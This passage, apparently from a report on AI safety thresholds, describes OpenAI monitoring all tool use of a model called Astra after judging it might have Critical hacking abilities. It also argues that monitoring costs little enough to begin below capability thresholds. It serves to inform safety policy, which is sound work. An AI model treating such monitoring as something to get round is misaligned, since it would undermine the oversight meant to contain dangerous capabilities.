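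The right margin also depends on what the developer will do when a model exceeds it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities and began monitoring all use of the model with tools, before confirming the rating in its September 1 post. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computation it monitors, which is a much smaller burden than stopping work on a model. A developer could therefore start monitoring while a score is still well below the threshold, and use a smaller margin for deciding whether to delay a release.
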